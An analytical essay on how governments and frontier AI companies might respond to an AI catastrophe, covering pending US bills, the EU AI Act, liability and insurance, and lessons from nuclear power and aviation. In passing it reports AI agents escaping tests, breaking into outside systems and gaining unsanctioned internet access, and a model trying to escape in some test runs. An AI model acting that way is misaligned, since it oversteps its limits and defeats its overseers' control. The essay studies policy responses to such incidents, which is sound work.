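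A government would have the most trouble with an attack by someone running an altered open-weight model on private computers. Investigators might never find out which model the attacker used, or be sure that the attacker had used AI at all. In a scenario from one reply to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a nuclear warhead explodes in a city. Some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others suspect human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later, the evidence that AI was responsible is fairly convincing, but the explosion is no longer news and the public is still unsure.

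Officials who wanted to act in such a case might restrict chips and rented computing power, or impose new rules on the large American developers. They might choose those developers because they could reach them, even though the developers' models had nothing to do with the attack. The market for frontier AI could then shrink without the public becoming much safer.

### What the companies are preparing for

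The AI companies take the risk of a political backlash seriously. In October 2026, Curi reported in Axios on private planning by executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, who thought a large cyberattack was the most likely trigger for a backlash. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but said these "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Companies often rehearse unlikely disasters, so the exercises are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. The expectations of so many insiders are more worrying, though people who give a reporter anonymous forecasts face no consequences if they are wrong.

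The companies' planners assumed that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down, and they responded mainly by hurrying to educate members of Congress. They thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time but wanted to influence the proposals that politicians would pick up after a first catastrophe. Birkland gives a similar account of how laws get made in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006). He found that a disaster seldom produces new ideas, and that the laws passed soon afterwards mostly contain proposals somebody had been promoting for years.

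The planners saw obstacles to a shutdown in the fragile economy, the spread of open-weight models and an ageing Congress that might be out of its depth. These obstacles are real, but the industry also benefits if politicians believe a shutdown is impossible. A Democratic aide told Curi that the parties could work together in a real crisis, as they had in 2008 and during Covid. Both times, Congress spent most of the emergency money on keeping banks, businesses and households afloat. An AI crisis that threatened data-centre lenders could therefore lead to a rescue as easily as a ban.

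### The legal powers in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The table adds two other American bills and the European Union's AI Act, the only one of the six that is already law.

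| Measure | Could it halt use? | Could it halt development? | What conditions would it set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, of a dangerous model | It could limit the pace and forbid fully automated AI research | Government testing, safety standards and liability |
| MONITOR Act | It could keep a new model off the market | Mostly indirectly, by blocking sales | Approval before release |
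| FRONTIER Act | Yes, of a dangerous model (July version) | Yes, of a dangerous model (July version) | Outside evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, in an emergency | It could suspend a model that already exists | Developers must be able to shut their models down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Only of the systems it bans | Yes, across advanced AI | A new federal department for AI |
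| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Hardly, because it exempts research | Transparency and risk reduction |

The emergency powers would matter most in the first days after a catastrophe. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, sale or internal use on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). One threshold for such a risk is 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Secretary could act before anyone had died, but would need evidence that many people might die.

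The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise a similar power, "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three main proposals, but point out that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, so if a catastrophe happened in the first year, the government could stop a model but would not yet have the testing system to help decide when to let it return.

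The AI Kill Switch Act shows how quickly politicians can respond to an event. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies. Curi notes that the idea has some support within the industry, but experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems.

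The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, it could remove some current models, even though it is aimed mainly at future ones.

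None of the American bills is likely to become law in its present form before the new year. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A catastrophe could produce such a majority. Without a catastrophe, the most restrictive proposals have little chance before 2029.

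The White House can act without Congress, though its current demands on companies are light. Companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the president's AI task force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. After a catastrophe, officials could probably lengthen the voluntary delay just by asking, since few companies would want to release a new model over the president's objection so soon afterwards.

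The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model within the EU, or fine the company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion could probably survive the maximum fine of $1.5 billion, but losing the European market would cost it much more.

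The first test may come soon. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the Commission could formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic in December, or perhaps January, over AI agents that broke out of tests. As of 6 December, the Commission had only asked for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents were being tested. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as failures to assess risk. If the exemption applies, as the companies' lawyers argue, the Commission might be unable to stop such an experiment, though it could ban a resulting product that harmed Europeans.

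### Voters and China

Many Americans already favour slower development. In a Gallup survey published in 2025, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. Later that year, a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proved safe, or should never be built. In December 2026, Hashim and colleagues announced a poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

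These surveys asked mainly about future systems, which respondents could oppose without giving anything up. They don't show that people would accept losing the chatbot they use at work. A politician reading them after a catastrophe would find it much safer politically to pause the training of new models than to switch off existing ones. The surveys also measured opinion at a calm time. Support for a halt would probably rise sharply after a catastrophe and then fall as news coverage declined, so a bill already written would have a much better chance of passing than one that took a year to draft.

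Rivalry with China is the most common objection to a halt. Axios describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if everyone slows down but whoever pauses alone risks falling behind. Even so, two of the companies in the race, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported a call in July for governments to coordinate on slowing risky jumps in capability.

A catastrophe's effect on this calculation would depend on its cause. If an American model escaped its developer's control and blacked out American cities, the president might decide that racing to build the next one was dangerous whatever China did. Chinese leaders might draw the same lesson about their own models. After Fukushima, China suspended approvals for new nuclear plants for about a year and a half, although the accident was in Japan and China intended to keep expanding nuclear power. But if Americans believed that China had used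 AI to attack them, Congress would be more likely to pay for new military models than to pause them.

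## Does the fear of losing the market make AI companies more careful?

Fear of losing their customers might make AI companies careful without a government forcing them to be. The argument is that a catastrophe would destroy many years of expected profits, and executives know this, so they will pay for safety even if no law requires it.

If a company expects future profits worth 1,000 and sees a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that ends the market, precautions that halve that chance are worth 10 to it. Anthropic's warning to shareholders about accidents at other companies suggests that at least some developers recognise the danger.

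But executives may doubt that customers would leave. Most passengers who avoided the DC-10 after the 1989 crash returned within two months, and OpenAI kept its business customers after the July intrusion. If the company's executives think a catastrophe has only a one in five chance of ending the market, the same precautions are worth 2.

AI companies may also expect the government to rescue them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". Trout thinks it is growing because American administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as vital to the economy and national security. Executives who expect a harsh political backlash have less reason to count on a rescue, but Trout adds that founders of technology start-ups tend to be unusually optimistic and comfortable with risk.

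### Why a frightened company might still spend too little

Even a company that expects to lose its market may leave safety to others, because firms in an industry share a reputation. Suppose ten equal firms share a loss of 100 from any accident. A firm that spends 20 to prevent its own accident saves the industry 100 but itself only 10. The table assumes that each firm will have one accident unless it spends the 20.

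| What the firms do | Cost to each careful firm | Cost to each careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| All ten spend 20 | 20 | No careless firms |
| Nine spend 20 and one doesn't | 30 | 10 |
| Nobody spends anything | No careful firms | 100 |

All ten would be better off if everyone spent the money, but each can save 10 by leaving it to the others. Economists call this free-riding.

The result depends on the number of firms. With only four firms, each would bear 25 of the loss, so spending 20 would be worthwhile. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so free-riding may be a smaller problem for them than the example suggests. The firm at fault also tends to lose more than its rivals, which gives each firm another reason to be careful.

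Good intentions don't solve the problem either. Suppose ten well-meaning companies each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of them releases such a model.

Limited liability makes dangerous bets more attractive, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a start-up worth 50 could release a model early, with a 90 percent chance of gaining 20 and a 10 percent chance of causing damage of 500. The expected loss across everyone affected is 32. But the owners can lose only 50, so they expect a gain of 13.

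Trout emphasised this problem in 2024 but now considers it less important than others. The largest technology companies could easily pay $20 billion, about the most that insurers could cover. In 2025 Trout thought a bill of that size might bankrupt several start-ups, though Anthropic might be able to raise the money. Anthropic's reserve is now more than six times that amount, but the company needs the money for computing.

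Trout thinks the race for market share does more damage. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, so competition encourages that kind of safety. Research on preventing rare catastrophes attracts few customers, and rivals can copy the results. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of developers rushing tests for dangerous abilities and a survey in which about 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. In the first example, the precautions were worth at most 10 to the company. If they delayed a new model and rivals took 5 percent of the company's future profits as a result, the company would lose 50.

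### What nuclear operators did after 1979

American nuclear companies had strong reasons to prevent accidents before Three Mile Island, but many were careless anyway. Rees interviewed more than a hundred people for *Hostages of Each Other* and found that safety practices before the accident were appalling. An insurer already covered the plants' liability to the public, and since 1975 the law had required reactor owners to help pay for one another's worst accidents. Yet Trout points out that the owners didn't create an effective body to police themselves until one of them had a disaster.

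Within months, in December 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to watch a plant's employees at work. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the heads of the other utilities, so an executive whose plant does badly faces embarrassment in front of peers.

The utilities also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). It sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, says that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant could hardly get insurance without it.

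When peer pressure failed, INPO could turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close plants. The commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Trout describes how INPO forced out a plant owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the commission.

The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but regulators had also tightened their rules and operators had gained experience.

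The system left some serious problems unsolved. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from a group that monitors the American government, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing, affecting at least 62 plants. Regulators had officially "resolved" some of these issues as early as 1978.

### Could AI companies copy the nuclear system?

Bhardwaj recommends the nuclear industry as a model for AI companies, but warns that if one company releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards, others may take it as permission to do the same. Companies that depend on one another's good behaviour can therefore make one another more careless as well as more careful.

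Trout examined when insurers reduce accidents instead of just paying for them. They do this best when they specialise in one industry, are owned by their customers and cover a few very large risks. Clear liability also helps, because an insurer can then save money only by preventing harm, not by helping its customers avoid blame in court. The table compares the two industries on these conditions and a few others.

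| Condition | American reactors after 1979 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few customers with very large risks | Yes | Yes |
| A specialised insurer that the companies own | NEIL | None |
| Clear liability | The plant's owner is responsible | Courts have yet to settle most questions |
| A technology that changes slowly | Yes | No, new models appear every few months |
| A regulator that can shut a company's operations | Yes | Not in the United States, and only partly in Europe |
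| Little competition between members | Yes, most utilities had their own territory | No |

The lack of competition between utilities probably made INPO much easier to run. A utility in Pennsylvania lost no customers when it taught one in Georgia to run a reactor better. But an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's laboratory might learn valuable secrets. Antitrust authorities might also object if the two companies agreed to delay their products. AI developers have a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout considers it very far from being another INPO.

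Trout therefore still wants the law to require insurance. The 2025 paper proposes that a few leading developers each carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, which they could not buy from their own subsidiaries. If they failed to form a mutual insurer, the government would make insurance companies create a joint one. Insurers suggested a range of prices to Trout for smaller policies. At 10 percent of the limit, near the top of that range, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which Anthropic now earns in little more than a day.

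Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, though AIUC didn't fund the research. The paper acknowledges that insurers are bad at pricing dangers nobody has thought of and have trouble preventing losses caused by criminals. Both weaknesses matter a great deal for AI.

### What AI companies did in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its most valuable work in 2026. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains the first pause. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI was also worried that its coming model, Astra, might be able to break into well-protected systems without human guidance.

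OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards used extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models were using. If an alarm suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

On 1 September, between the two pauses, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the company's worries about Astra and described the safeguards it would use to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. Together the two pauses lasted less than four weeks, although some work stayed on hold for longer.

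Fear of losing customers could explain these pauses, but so could other motives. OpenAI had to secure its own computers, it faced possible lawsuits and new laws, and many of its staff fear a catastrophe for reasons unrelated to profit. Both pauses followed security failures, which suggests that actual incidents influenced the company more than the possibility of one did. The nuclear industry similarly founded INPO after Three Mile Island.

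A costly delay before any incident would be better evidence of foresight. Anthropic described something close to this when it said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). But the article doesn't give the length or cost of the delay, and Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems that summer.

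OpenAI has also asked its competitors to accept common limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested comparing companies' progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

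*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "We would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. OpenAI also argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals, the same problem as in the example of the ten firms. If OpenAI believes this, it doesn't expect fear of losing the market to restrain the industry without an agreement.

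The proposal could also benefit OpenAI commercially, since a common limit would stop a rival from overtaking it. As *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes, OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the first safety check. Rivals could therefore endorse the idea without giving anything up.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

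Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what most of the companies' employees think. But many employees own shares that would lose value if their company stopped releasing models, so they have a financial reason to play down the danger. The companies are keeping these models internal for now, which may be because fear makes them careful, but they could also be planning to release them as soon as a competitor does.

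OpenAI has gone some way towards outside inspection. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the company was letting four outside groups, including METR, examine its models and safeguards from inside OpenAI. Because the groups are independent researchers rather than competitors, trade secrets are less of a problem. But unlike INPO's inspections, theirs aren't tied to an insurer that could make a bad result expensive.

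### A reason to hide accidents

The threat of losing customers can also encourage a company to keep quiet. Suppose admitting an accident would cost it 30 in lost business, while hiding it would cost nothing if it stayed secret and 100 if it came out. Hiding it would then cost less on average if the chance of discovery were below 30 percent. If customers reacted twice as strongly to an admission, that threshold would rise to 60 percent. Doubling the penalty for a cover-up to 200 would bring it back to 30 percent. Cruise faced a penalty of this kind when it lost its driverless permits, partly because it had misled regulators.

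Nuclear companies had the same temptation. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose failings at both companies. Trout recounts that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle before more came out. INPO's inspection reports are also confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the public had no right to the copies INPO had voluntarily given to regulators. The secrecy may have made plant staff more honest with inspectors, but it kept people living near a badly run plant from learning about its problems.

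*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of troubling behaviour by AI models, many of them not yet public. That doesn't prove the companies were hiding them. Some cases came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, most had caused no known harm, and the investigations were still going on. Anthropic had also published some unflattering results, including that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5 percent of test runs in which it couldn't complete the task any other way. California's claim that OpenAI didn't disclose most of its losses of control is more serious, but it remains unproven.

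Aviation found a way to make reporting less risky. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

In 1976 the government created a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, because NASA had no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons, and aviation regulators usually waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar system for AI would let developers learn from each other's near misses. But if it also kept the companies' names secret, customers would find it harder to avoid the careless ones.
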